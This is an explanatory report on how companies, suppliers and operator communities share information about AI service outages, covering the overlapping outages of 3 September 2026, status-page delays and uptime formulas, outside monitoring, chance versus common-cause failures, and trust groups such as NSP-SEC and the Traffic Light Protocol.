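# How Organizations Share Information About AI Outages and Systemic Failures

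## Why no single organization can see a shared AI failure

An outage is a period when a service is unavailable, or so degraded that users cannot do what they rely on it for. When an artificial intelligence (AI) service has an outage, the companies that run it, their suppliers and the organizations that rely on it each know part of what went wrong. They share this information through public status pages, private contacts among engineers, reports to regulators, incident databases and membership bodies that circulate warnings. Most of these arrangements come from older fields, mainly cybersecurity and finance.

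AI outages seem to be getting more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarizes figures from the company that owns Downdetector, a website where users report problems with online services. Four major AI apps had six days of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, where a heavy day means more than ten times the service's median number of complaints. (Complaints are a rough measure. A service with more users gets more of them, so part of the rise may be growth in use.)

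### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, California time, three of the best-known AI services failed in overlapping windows. Anthropic began posting about elevated errors in several of its Claude models at 13:23 UTC and gave 16:16 as the end of the impact. SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI, listed its chatbot Grok as down from 13:30 until 17:05. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex became unavailable for some users at about 14:43 and that a solution was in place by about 15:17. OpenAI's public notices gave later times. *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of those notices published by the monitoring firm Pulsetic, lists the first at 14:58, a mitigation at 15:50 and the all-clear at 16:55.

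Each company explained its outage in a sentence or two. OpenAI blamed a routing error, a fault in directing traffic to the right machines. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" and identified no outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its compute center in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

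Anthropic is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in a research group's directory of data centers, lists Anthropic as the user of that Memphis site, under a May 2026 agreement for all of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic as a user of a second, larger site in the city, alongside SpaceXAI itself and the coding company Cursor. One fault in Memphis could plausibly have taken down both Grok and part of Claude, whose troubles began within seven minutes of each other. That would be a common cause, meaning a single fault, such as a failed data center or a bad update, that brings down several services at once.

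But Anthropic did not confirm this theory, and it does not obviously explain OpenAI's outage, which began more than an hour later. OpenAI gave its own explanation, and Epoch AI does not list it as a user of either site. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, the next suppliers to suspect, had reported no major incidents when journalists checked. People locked out of Claude and Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and strained it, but OpenAI's statements that day neither confirm this nor rule it out. The overlap in time makes a shared cause more likely but does not prove one, and on 4 September Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) still described a shared cause as unconfirmed.

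It is uncertain even which services failed. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage and recorded no incident on its status dashboard. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), an early Axios story that relied on Downdetector, included that caveat, but other accounts left it out. The University of Iowa told its staff and students that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were having outages. It did not mention Grok, and on the cause it could say only that the providers were investigating. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary of the day, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), lists all four services and says the companies confirmed the disruptions, although Google had not.

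### The layers of an AI service

An AI product that looks like one system to its user is usually a stack of several companies' systems. The top layer is the application, the program a person uses, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a bank's customer-service tool. The application sends each request to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the trained model and returns an answer. Model providers rent much of their computing from cloud operators such as Microsoft Azure. The cloud operators keep their machines in data centers, which are buildings full of chips with their own power and cooling. The operators' private lines and the public internet connect all these layers. A company can also operate in more than one layer. SpaceXAI, for example, owns the chips in Memphis, runs its own model on some of them and rents others to a rival.

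Each organization mostly monitors only its own layer of the system. An application developer sees requests time out or return a generic error code, and can conclude that something further down has broken, but not what. A model provider knows which of its own programs are failing and whether all or only some of its customers are affected. It cannot see inside a supplier's network or directly tell whether a competitor using the same supplier is also having trouble. A cloud operator can compare thousands of customers, but may not know what a customer's software is for or who depends on it. Data center staff know about power, cooling and broken hardware, and network operators know where traffic is flowing and where it has stopped.

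Organizations in several of these positions have given accounts of the outage of 23 July 2026, and its cause is known. It began at 14:44 UTC in Azure's West US region, in California, when Microsoft set out to repair one optical device in its network. Because of a defect, the software that identifies which equipment a repair will affect listed every optical device leading out of one data center. A safety check should have caught the mistake, but it examined each device separately and did not consider the effect of losing them all at once. The routes disappeared, and traffic could not enter or leave the region.

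Microsoft had the best view of anyone and still struggled to identify the cause. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), Surfing Complexity's commentary on Microsoft's review, describes the misleading signals. Physical links looked healthy, but outside networks could not reach Azure, so the fault resembled a routing problem between Azure and those networks. Engineers looked for a recent change that could have caused the outage but could not connect it to the repair. The blogger guesses that this was because only the preparations had run and the repair itself never appeared in the log. Engineers began to reverse the change at 17:45, three hours into the outage.

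One layer up, OpenAI (2026) saw requests between its own services and their dependencies fail or time out. Its engineers started shifting traffic away from the region at about 15:49, which they could do without knowing the cause. During the outage, BTW Media noted that OpenAI had publicly mentioned a "downstream infrastructure provider" but had not disclosed its name, the region or the root cause. OpenAI's later write-up also omitted the name. However, it puts the start of the trouble at 14:44 and the return of the region's connectivity by about 18:26, the same times as in Microsoft's timeline, and describes what is recognizably the same botched maintenance. The provider was almost certainly Azure, but an outsider has to compare the two companies' documents to learn this.

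Other customers of Azure were in much the same position. The database company MongoDB first posted that it was investigating connection problems; in MongoDB's *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) the entry changes to "identified" at 16:38, once Azure had confirmed a network fault. Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, counted 19 dependent services that acknowledged the outage on their status pages, some within minutes and others more than three hours after it began. The true number is probably higher, because a count of this kind misses any firm that does not name its supplier. (Barua founded a company that sells status-page monitoring, and so has an interest in the subject.)

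A systemic failure is one that spreads through shared dependence until it disrupts many organizations or a whole sector. The 23 July failure was a mild example. It affected one region for about five hours, and many customers elsewhere noticed nothing.

Symptoms alone would not have identified the cause. In a write-up of a different incident, OpenAI described errors across the same products (ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies' software uses to call its models). That time, OpenAI had caused the errors itself with a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use.

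Even a company that owns the broken layer may not find the cause quickly. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure on 29 September, in the Sweden Central region, of the service through which the company sells access to OpenAI's models. A planned software deployment had emptied caches (stores of recently used data) at a busy hour, and traffic to a system behind them rose to about twenty times its normal level. Automated health checks then made the failure worse by restarting machines that could no longer reach their database. Monitoring raised the alarm 14 minutes after customers were first affected. Although all the evidence was inside Microsoft, engineers needed almost six hours to restore service and did not trace the surge to the deployment until half an hour after that.

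### Accidents and attacks

The July outage and the one in Sweden were accidents. Some observers suspected an attack on 3 September, but none of the three companies mentioned one in its statements that day. Whether an outage is an accident or an attack matters because many sharing schemes began in cybersecurity and cover only attacks. A firm whose data center fails without an attack may find that its scheme has no channel for reporting the failure, or that the legal protection it counted on does not apply.

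In the first hours, though, an attack and an accidental failure can look alike, to machines as well as to people. As the network was recovering on 23 July, the provider's automated defenses against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target) switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic that OpenAI's services needed. OpenAI's engineers had to get the provider to lift the protections. OpenAI's services fully recovered at about 21:26, an hour and three quarters after Microsoft considered its own recovered. An organization that waits to find out whether it is under attack before sharing anything will often share too late.

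### Five kinds of information

"Information about outages" lumps together five things, which different people hold and which go stale at different speeds.

| Kind | Who holds it | Who needs it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current status: what is failing now, and for whom | Each provider for its own services; customers and outside monitors in part | Every organization that depends on the service | Within minutes |
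| Cause: what failed and why | The firm whose layer broke, once it has worked it out | Engineers at affected firms; later, anyone with similar systems | A working guess within the hour, a full account within weeks |
| Dependence: who relies on which supplier, site or region | Suppliers and customers, each for their direct contracts; nobody for the whole chain | Customers choosing a backup; authorities looking for weak points | Before anything fails |
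| Near misses: events that could have caused an outage or harm but did not | The engineers who caught them | Firms that could make the same mistake | Weeks or months |
| Threat indicators: technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address, that others can search for in their own systems | Attacked firms, security companies, government agencies | Likely next targets | Minutes to hours, before the attacker changes methods |

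Current status is the easiest information to get, because most large providers run a public status page that lists which of their services are working and describes current and past incidents. The provider decides when to post there and how much to disclose. Causes are published later, if at all, in a post-incident report, which is the provider's account, written after recovery, of what failed, why and what will change. OpenAI labeled its entry for 3 September "Write-up published" only once the incident was over. Publishing the status first is reasonable, because customers can switch to another service without knowing the cause, and a wrong guess at the cause may send engineers at a dozen firms after the wrong fault.

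A customer can see only part of what its AI suppliers depend on. Suppose a company had kept Grok as its backup for Claude. On 3 September both would have been down at once, and it would hardly have mattered to the company whether the two failures were connected. It could have learned beforehand from public sources that Anthropic rents computers from Grok's owner, but not which of its own requests ran in Memphis. Its supplier may not have been free to tell it.

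Near misses are the least visible incidents, because customers don't notice them and status pages don't record them. A near miss could have exposed the flaw in Microsoft's safety check. If an earlier repair had put two or three extra devices on the list and an engineer had wondered why, Microsoft would have found the defect without cutting off a region, and other operators could have examined their own checks. Threat indicators, such as an address or a file signature, are much easier to share. An indicator fits in a line of text, another firm's software can search for it automatically, and it need not reveal much about the victim.

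Firms have ordinary reasons for keeping the rest to themselves. Explaining a failure draws attention to it, and a commentator on the mailing list Privacy Forum found it easy to see why companies are reluctant to explain how heavily promoted services can break down over large areas. A frank account of the cause can help a customer who wants to sue, and a regulator may read it as an admission. Rivals can learn from it who supplies whom and where the weak spots are. Commercial ties also discourage disclosure. Willison (2026) quotes a securities filing in which SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, put Anthropic's payments for computing at $1.25 billion a month, under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. With that much at stake, neither has much to gain from discussing the other's faults in public. Writing for outsiders also takes engineers away from repairs, and much of the benefit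 goes to firms that did none of the work.

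## Finding out whether an outage is local or shared

When a company's requests to an AI service start failing, the fault may be in the company's own network, at the provider, or at a supplier that several providers share. The right response depends on the cause. Switching to a second provider works well if only the first is down, but it won't fix a broken office router and may fail if both providers rent from the same data center. Engineers usually check the provider's status page first, then look for outside evidence, such as complaints from other users or automated tests.

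### How a status page works

A status page divides a provider's products into components and gives the current state of each. Anthropic's page (2026) has separate entries for its chat site, API, coding tool and several other products, including the versions of Claude that customers reach through other companies' clouds. A component can be operational, degraded, in partial outage, in major outage or under maintenance. A major outage affects most of a service's users, and a partial one affects a relatively small fraction (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*).

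Each incident gets its own entry, which moves through standard stages. "Investigating" means staff have started looking for the problem, "identified" means they have found it, "monitoring" means they have applied a fix and are watching it, and "resolved" means they consider the incident over. A post-incident report may follow. The entry also has an impact level. The product Statuspage calculates this level from the states of the components unless someone overrides it, according to ffflorian's *Interface API*, the documentation for a program that reads Statuspage pages.

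People make most of the decisions behind a status page. Atlassian, which makes Statuspage, has a help page called *Display historical uptime of components* with instructions for editing the uptime history by hand, for customers who forgot to update their page during an incident or mistakenly left an incident open for days.

Many status pages also offer the same information as a feed that software can read. New Relic, a monitoring company, documents a feed with a single indicator for the whole page (none, minor, major or critical), the state of each component and a list of unresolved incidents. A customer's program can fetch this every minute and switch to a backup when something changes. The feed is no more accurate than the page, since both draw on the same entries. Its labels also need careful reading. In Anthropic's sample response for its feed, the description is "Partial System Outage"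 but the indicator is "major".

OpenAI, Anthropic and the three largest cloud operators (Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, or AWS) run public pages, but some publish more than others. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports from the three clouds and extracted a root cause only from Azure's. Their Google sample ends in 2021 and their AWS sample in 2022, so both companies may explain more now. The table's word counts are averages from that study.

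| Provider | How it divides the page | What it publishes about an incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | APIs, ChatGPT, Codex and a version for US government customers | Short standard messages; a separate write-up for some incidents |
| Anthropic | Individual products, plus Claude as sold through other clouds | Short messages, often with the start and end of the impact; sometimes mentions an outside supplier |
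| Google Cloud | Products and regions | Long reports (533 words) |
| AWS | Services and regions | Brief entries (151 words); separate summaries of the largest events |
| Azure | Widespread incidents only | Long reviews (575 words) that include the cause |

The cloud operators also show each signed-in customer a private view of problems with its own resources. This helps that customer, but it means a fault affecting a few hundred companies may never appear on the public page, where those companies could learn that others have the same problem.

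The most useful detail on a status page for telling a local failure from a shared one is the name of a supplier. Providers do not always give it. OpenAI (2024) blamed a login failure that August on a third-party authentication provider it did not name. On 12 November 2026, Anthropic's connection to Microsoft 365 began to fail. Anthropic first posted that it was investigating, then blamed "an upstream provider". Four and a half hours after the first post, it named Microsoft and linked to Microsoft's status page.

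### How late the pages are, and why

After an incident ends, Anthropic sometimes adds the time its impact began, which lets readers work out how long the company took to post about it. The table covers an April outage, from Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026), and the five incidents from the first half of November for which the company gave a start time.

| What failed (2026) | Impact began (UTC) | First post (UTC) | Delay |
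|---|---|---|---|
| Chat site unreachable, API errors, 28 April | 17:34 | 17:41 | 7 minutes |
| Errors in one model, 8 November | 08:18 | 08:28 | 10 minutes |
| Errors in several models, 16 November | 07:32 | 07:49 | 17 minutes |
| Purchases and plan changes, 14 November | 02:34 | 02:54 | 20 minutes |
| Microsoft 365 connection, 12 November | 16:03 | 17:52 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Signing in with an Apple account, 14 November | 00:29 | 07:11 | 6 hours 42 minutes |

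Six incidents at one company are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect. The provider notices quickly when its main product breaks, but a fault in one feature that mainly affects new accounts, as the Apple one did, can go unannounced overnight. Even a short delay can take up most of an outage. The failure of 8 November lasted 14 minutes, and the notice reached customers only four minutes before it ended.

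Delays also occur at other companies. Chu and colleagues reconstructed a ChatGPT outage of 10 April 2024 in which user complaints rose at around 17:30 and OpenAI posted about it at 17:56. They also reviewed 537 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI published up to August 2024. In 11.55% of them, the first and only entry appeared after the incident was over. Only 6.15% had a post-incident report.

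Part of the delay comes from the provider not knowing there is a problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from tools for other kinds of software. Incidents that people reported also took longer to fix.

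Monitoring may have improved since. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs AI models for customers. Automated alerts caught 115 of them, or 74%, before any customer complained, but missed about a quarter. This figure is not quite comparable with Chen and colleagues', which covers incidents of every severity, because severe incidents are presumably easier for a monitor to spot.

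A second source of delay is human approval. Monitors could easily post to the page automatically, but they would also post false alarms, and some customers would switch providers unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Many real incidents also end without intervention. In 75 of Ranganathan and colleagues' 156 cases, engineers only watched. Waiting a few minutes before posting is therefore defensible, but waiting an hour is harder to defend.

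### How the pages understate outages

Most AI failures are partial and look small on a status page that shows averages. Of the 156 severe incidents, 150 affected a single endpoint (an address where the system serves a model). A customer who used that endpoint might have had no service while the provider's overall error rate barely changed. OpenAI warns on its status page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers may see different availability.

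The usual formula for uptime discounts these failures further. On Statuspage, the share of time that counts as downtime is

(major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ total minutes.

Partial outages are weighted by 0.3, so an hour of partial outage counts as 18 minutes. Chu and colleagues report that Claude's status page recorded 3,017 minutes of outage between July 2023 and August 2024, nearly all of it partial, and that the weighting reduces this to 983 minutes. The factor is a reasonable guess at how a partial outage feels to the average user, but it describes no actual customer, since most are unaffected and some are entirely cut off.

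Degradation that falls short of a partial outage may not count against a service's official uptime. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that OpenAI logged errors in four components of Codex on 3 September 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's page showed 100% uptime for Codex over 90 days when checked the next day.

Contracts give providers another reason to report outages sparingly. Large cloud contracts commonly promise a minimum availability, such as 99.9% in a month, and credit the customer's bill when the provider misses it. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a single hour-long outage can cost the provider money. Customers normally have to claim the credit, and they won't if they never hear of the outage. The effect on status pages is probably modest, though, because the contracts usually define downtime by measured error rates,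 so the provider owes the credit even if its status page stays green.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers from January 2025 to October 2026 and found that 95% of the providers' status reports gave no root cause. Among disruptions to AI models with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier. This suggests that supplier failures are common, but the figure is probably too high because providers have less reason to hide a cause when someone else was at fault.

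### User reports, probes and network measurement

Downdetector counts users' complaints in 15-minute intervals and flags a problem when the count rises sharply above the service's normal level. This can reveal failures that the provider never posts. In *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, Cetin (2021) gathered 221,711 Downdetector reports about AWS, Azure and Google Cloud from 2018 to 2020. One of the two highest monthly peaks for AWS came in October 2019, when AWS's status page had no matching report. News accounts at the time described a denial-of-service attack.

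Complaints also follow the course of a failure quite well. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), one of several projects that compare the two kinds of record, plots user reports from a July 2020 failure of the code-hosting service GitHub. The reports climb through the morning and drop as GitHub finishes its recovery.

The number of complaints depends on who is using a service and what they notice, as well as on whether the service is working. A user whose chatbot has stopped working cannot tell whether the model, the login system or the phone company is at fault, and may blame the wrong one. The roughly 500 complaints about Gemini on 3 September 2026 may have been misdirected in this way. In Cetin's data, almost nobody complained about AWS or Azure at weekends, perhaps because few people were at work to notice. Downdetector can also miss a failure at night that affects only automated software calling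 an AI model, because no user is there to report it. Complaint numbers can also change as people join or leave a service. *Cloud Uptime Archive* lists 23 Twitter failures with 1,084 user reports in the year before the company went private in October 2022, and 13 failures with 199 reports in the year after, a drop from 47 reports per failure to 15. The failures may have become milder, or the people who used to report them may have left.

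Analysts must also choose a threshold, and that choice can produce the result. Cetin concluded that failures last longer in users' reports than in providers' reports. But the method counts a service as failing whenever complaints exceed that day's 75th percentile, so up to a quarter of any day, nearly six hours, is classed as failure regardless of how bad the day was. The count of 51 heavy days at AI apps in early 2026 has a similar weakness. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude accounted for 39 of them. Because the threshold is a multiple of each service's own median, a service that normally gets few complaints can pass it with far fewer complaints than ChatGPT would need.

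Probes can detect an outage without relying on user reports. A probe is an automated test request. For example, a program might send a model a one-line prompt every minute and record whether an answer comes back and how fast. If probes from several cities fail at once, the fault is not in the customer's office. But *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which compares companies that serve the same openly available models, warns that rapid probing can trigger a provider's rate limits, so the tester causes the failures it records. The probes in that study also passed through an intermediary, whose delays are hard to separate from the provider's.

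Even recognizing a failure can be difficult. Web servers attach a numeric code to each reply, and programs normally take the success code to mean that the request worked. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), another comparison of such companies, describes providers that send the success code with an error message inside, or report a failure with an empty reply. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, the system returned an answer without any error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. A probe that checks only for a reply would miss nearly all of these.

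Researchers and monitoring companies also track which internet addresses respond, which routes networks announce to one another and how much traffic flows. This works well for network faults, such as the Azure failure of July 2026, but is much less useful for typical AI failures. In 115 of the 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, the main symptom was error code 500, which means that the server received the request but failed to process it. Network monitoring would not have detected these failures because the connection worked normally.

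### The AWS and Cloudflare outages of late 2025

Two large outages in the autumn of 2025 show how much a supplier can disclose during a failure, and how the failure can also disable the services that monitor outages.

At 06:48 UTC on 20 October 2025, AWS's largest region, in Northern Virginia, began to fail. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, so programs could no longer find it. The fault disrupted thousands of companies, including the AI search company Perplexity, and made it harder for customers to open support cases with AWS.

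AWS's first notice, at 07:11, mentioned only increased errors and delays in several services. At 08:26 it identified DynamoDB as badly affected, and at 09:01 it gave a likely cause, a problem with looking up the database's address. It restored the address by about 09:25, although some services took until that evening to recover. AWS gave the explanation involving the two processes in a long summary later that week. A customer could therefore learn within 23 minutes that the problem was not its own, and within a little over two hours roughly what had broken, which is good by the standards of the AI providers. A company that relied on AWS through a supplier had a harder time, because it first had to know that the supplier ran in that region.

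Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. At about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, its network began returning errors to visitors. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software loads, and the software could not handle the larger file. Many people could not reach ChatGPT and Claude, among other services, although the models were presumably still running.

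Downdetector also used Cloudflare. People who went there to check whether ChatGPT was down often got an error page, so some of the complaints that would have shown the scale of the outage were never submitted. Many of Cloudflare's own customers could not log in to its control panel to route traffic around the fault. Then Cloudflare's status page failed too, although it ran on separate infrastructure so that it would survive such an event. That failure turned out to be a coincidence, but it was one reason Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack.

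Customers downstream learned little from their direct suppliers. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's notices from that day, shows that Anthropic attributed the incident to "a third-party vendor" about an hour before declaring it resolved. Anthropic did not name the vendor in those notices, though a reader who already knew about Cloudflare could guess. A company that wants an independent view of its suppliers should find out what its monitoring tools run on, and ideally keep at least one tool that uses a different network.

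### How often do separate services fail together by chance?

Engineers at Cloudflare took two simultaneous failures as evidence of a common cause, which was a natural inference but a wrong one. Simultaneous failures are weaker evidence of a common cause when the services would often fail together without one.

Chu and colleagues counted the days on which two services both had outages. Products of the same company often failed together. Claude had outages on 29 days, and Anthropic's API also had one on 24 of those days. They saw no correlation between different companies' outages, and suggested that users could keep one company's service as a backup for another's.

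That conclusion looks too strong for the pair that most people would want as each other's backup. ChatGPT had outages on 63 of 565 days, or 11%. If its outages had nothing to do with Claude's, about three of Claude's 29 bad days should also have been bad days for ChatGPT. The actual number was seven. Both companies have more incidents on weekdays, which explains part of the excess, but even if every outage had fallen on a weekday the expected number would be only 4.5. Seven could still easily be luck. The data are just too thin to establish that the two fail independently. (Sharing a cloud did not guarantee shared outages either. Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's, and they had no outage days in common.)

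If three services fail independently and each is down for a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is *p*³. A year has 8,760 hours, so they should all be down together for 8,760 × *p*³ hours a year. If each is down 2% of the time, that is 0.07 hours, or about four minutes. If minor degradation counts as being down and the figure is 10%, the overlap is 125 times as long, or almost nine hours.

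Real figures vary at least this widely. In early September 2026, the companies' official 90-day uptime figures implied that ChatGPT had been down 0.36% of the time and Claude's chat site 0.6%. Wu's registry counts the full length of any disruption to developers that lasted between one and 24 hours, which comes to 887 hours for OpenAI and 838 for Anthropic over 22 months. That is a little over 5% of the time for each, provided a company's incidents did not overlap. The two sets of figures cover different periods and products, but most of the gap probably comes from what each counts as an outage.

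It may help to turn hours into events. Suppose that a typical outage lasts two hours. Three independent services that are each down 2% of the time would then all be down together about once in nine and a half years, for 40 minutes on average. At 10%, it would happen 13 times a year. (In general the yearly number is 8,760 × 3*p*³/*d*, where *d* is the length of an outage in hours. The 3 is there because any of the three can be the last to fail.)

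Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that a common cause takes down all three services once every two years. Someone who sees all three fail should think a common cause about five times as likely as chance if they count only real outages, but chance about 26 times as likely as a common cause if they count every slowdown. The second ratio would be lower in practice, because counting slowdowns would also bring in some mild common-cause failures. It therefore helps to check that everyone means the same thing by a failure before arguing about whether two or three failures are connected.

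The assumption that outages are independent is also weaker than it looks, even for companies that share no supplier. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and that those at OpenAI and Anthropic also peak on weekdays, presumably because demand is high then and engineers are making changes. If all outages fell within those 40 hours of the week, three services that were each down 2% of the time would overlap for about 74 minutes a year instead of four. The true effect is smaller, since some outages happen at night. Observers also tend to choose which three services to count after the outages happen. Four big chatbots make four possible sets of three, and people would remark on a simultaneous outage in any of those sets.

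One outage can also cause another even when the two services share no equipment. When a provider fails, some of its users try a rival. If the failed service normally handles twice as much traffic as the rival and one request in ten moves across, the rival's load rises by 20%, perhaps within minutes where software does the switching. That increase could make a service already near its limit fail. Capacity overload from any source accounts for 19% of the disruptions to AI models in Wu's registry that had a stated cause. It may be what happened to ChatGPT on 3 September 2026.

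If users are moving from one service to another, the second should fail after the first, slow down or reject requests for lack of capacity, and recover soon after the first does. If a shared supplier has failed, the services should go down at nearly the same moment, and only the parts that run on that supplier should be affected. Outsiders can test this only roughly, because the times on status pages can be wrong by minutes to hours. Each provider can see from its own traffic whether a surge of requests came before its errors, so engineers who want an answer during the outage have to ask one another.

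## Coordinating repair through informal operator communities

Network engineers are used to asking one another for help because nobody is in charge of the whole internet. Each network tells its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and the neighbors often cannot check. If a network in another country wrongly claims a bank's addresses, the bank's traffic may go there. The bank's own provider cannot correct the mistake, so it has to find someone at the other network who can. *Creating connectivity* (Meier-Hahn, 2015) describes it as a paradox of the business that the companies compete but have no product to sell unless they cooperate.

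Engineers have built communities to coordinate repairs, mostly around mailing lists. Some are open to anyone. Others, called trust communities, are informal, vetted groups of operators who help one another during incidents.

### Open and closed lists

The North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) runs conferences and a large open mailing list, where discussion of outages was not always welcome. In a post to NANOG (1997), a subscriber whose earlier message had drawn complaints noted that the list's charter covered technical matters requiring cooperation among providers, and asked where else to discuss "mundane issues like fiber cuts". In *new list telco-outages*, Mauch (1999) announced a list for reports of cut cables and failed telephone switches.

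A broader outages list followed in 2006. *Outages mailing list* (virendra rode, 2006), which announced it, says that the US telecom regulator used to provide outage reports but seemed to have pulled back after the 11 September 2001 attacks over terrorism concerns. The list was meant to fill that gap. Its information page, *Outages*, invites users as well as providers to post, and suggests that one shared report of a cut cable could replace many separate support tickets. Nobody vets the subscribers or moderates the messages.

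Engineers can use an open list to find out quickly who else has a problem. But journalists, customers and attackers can read it too, so an engineer is unlikely to post an unconfirmed suspicion about an employer's equipment there. Closed groups for such messages include Ops-Trust, a vetted community of security engineers, and DNS-OARC, a more formal membership organization for people who run the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. NSP-SEC, a list for security staff at network service providers, ran from 2002 to January 2025. Its founding announcement on NANOG (2002) promised no press and "(hopefully) none of the 'bad guys.'"

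### Joining and leaving NSP-SEC

NSP-SEC published its rules, so outsiders can see how admission worked.

1. The applicant sent the moderators a form with an employer, a detailed job description, a 24-hour phone number, the networks they were responsible for and some references.
2. If the moderators were satisfied, they sent the applicant's details to the whole list.
3. At least two members had to vouch for the applicant, and at least one of them had to work for a different organization.
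4. Members had 48 hours to send the moderators any reservations in private. The moderators looked into these and decided.

Complaints about existing members also went to the moderators, who removed anything that identified the person complaining, forwarded the rest to the accused member and allowed 72 hours for a reply. Expelling a member required a majority of the moderators. Because people change jobs, the moderators re-vetted some members from time to time. Those members needed two new approvals, and members under review in the same round could not approve each other.

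In *Cooperation and Learning in Information Security*, Mathew quotes a security professional who explained that if someone leaks, the group may also expel whoever referred them, which makes people think twice before referring anyone. This rule is sensible because the person who made the referral knows the newcomer best and otherwise has little to lose.

Members of NSP-SEC had to offer data or services free of charge, acknowledge when they had acted on a warning, and not profit from what they read. The moderators did not want people who joined only to learn. Members could not forward a message, even to colleagues, without the sender's permission, so the moderators wanted people who could act on a warning themselves, by logging in to a router or phoning someone who would.

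### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many groups use a more flexible system, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), in which the sender puts a color label on a message to show how widely recipients may share it. A British government center created it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. An international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), now maintains it, and the version FIRST (2022) describes has four labels. The invented examples below show how engineers might have labeled their messages on 23 July 2026, when a botched repair cut off one of Microsoft's Azure regions.

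| Label | Who may see the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the conversation | A Microsoft engineer tells one counterpart at OpenAI that a repair tool may have caused the failure, but that this is only a guess |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, as far as they need to know | Microsoft warns OpenAI that the region may be down for hours, and OpenAI tells the business customers who need to switch |
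| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | An engineer warns other operators that automated defenses against attacks are dropping legitimate traffic as the region recovers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Microsoft posts that it is investigating a network fault |

A stricter form of amber, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, bars recipients from sharing with their clients. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, senders can add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force by themselves, but members of a trust community have reason to follow them because violations can lead to expulsion.

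Labeling a message red lets the sender be frank, but the recipient may be unable to use it. An OpenAI engineer who could not tell colleagues why a region had failed could still have moved traffic away from it, but only if they had the authority to act alone.

### The Conficker Working Group

One of the best-documented cases of informal coordination was a response to an attack rather than an outage. The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, infected millions of Windows machines starting in November 2008. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a history of the response, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 participants.

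Computers infected with the Conficker worm had to contact its author for instructions. Defenders could easily have blocked a fixed web address, so the worm calculated 250 new addresses every day, under eight endings such as .com and .org. The author needed to register only one of them. But researchers took the program apart and worked out the formula, which let them calculate the same lists in advance. If the researchers registered all the addresses first, the infected machines would contact them instead, and they could count the infections.

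FireEye, a security company, had recently tried this against Srizbi, another network of infected computers. It kept control of the network for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to keep buying addresses. The first researchers to tackle Conficker also registered addresses one at a time with their own money.

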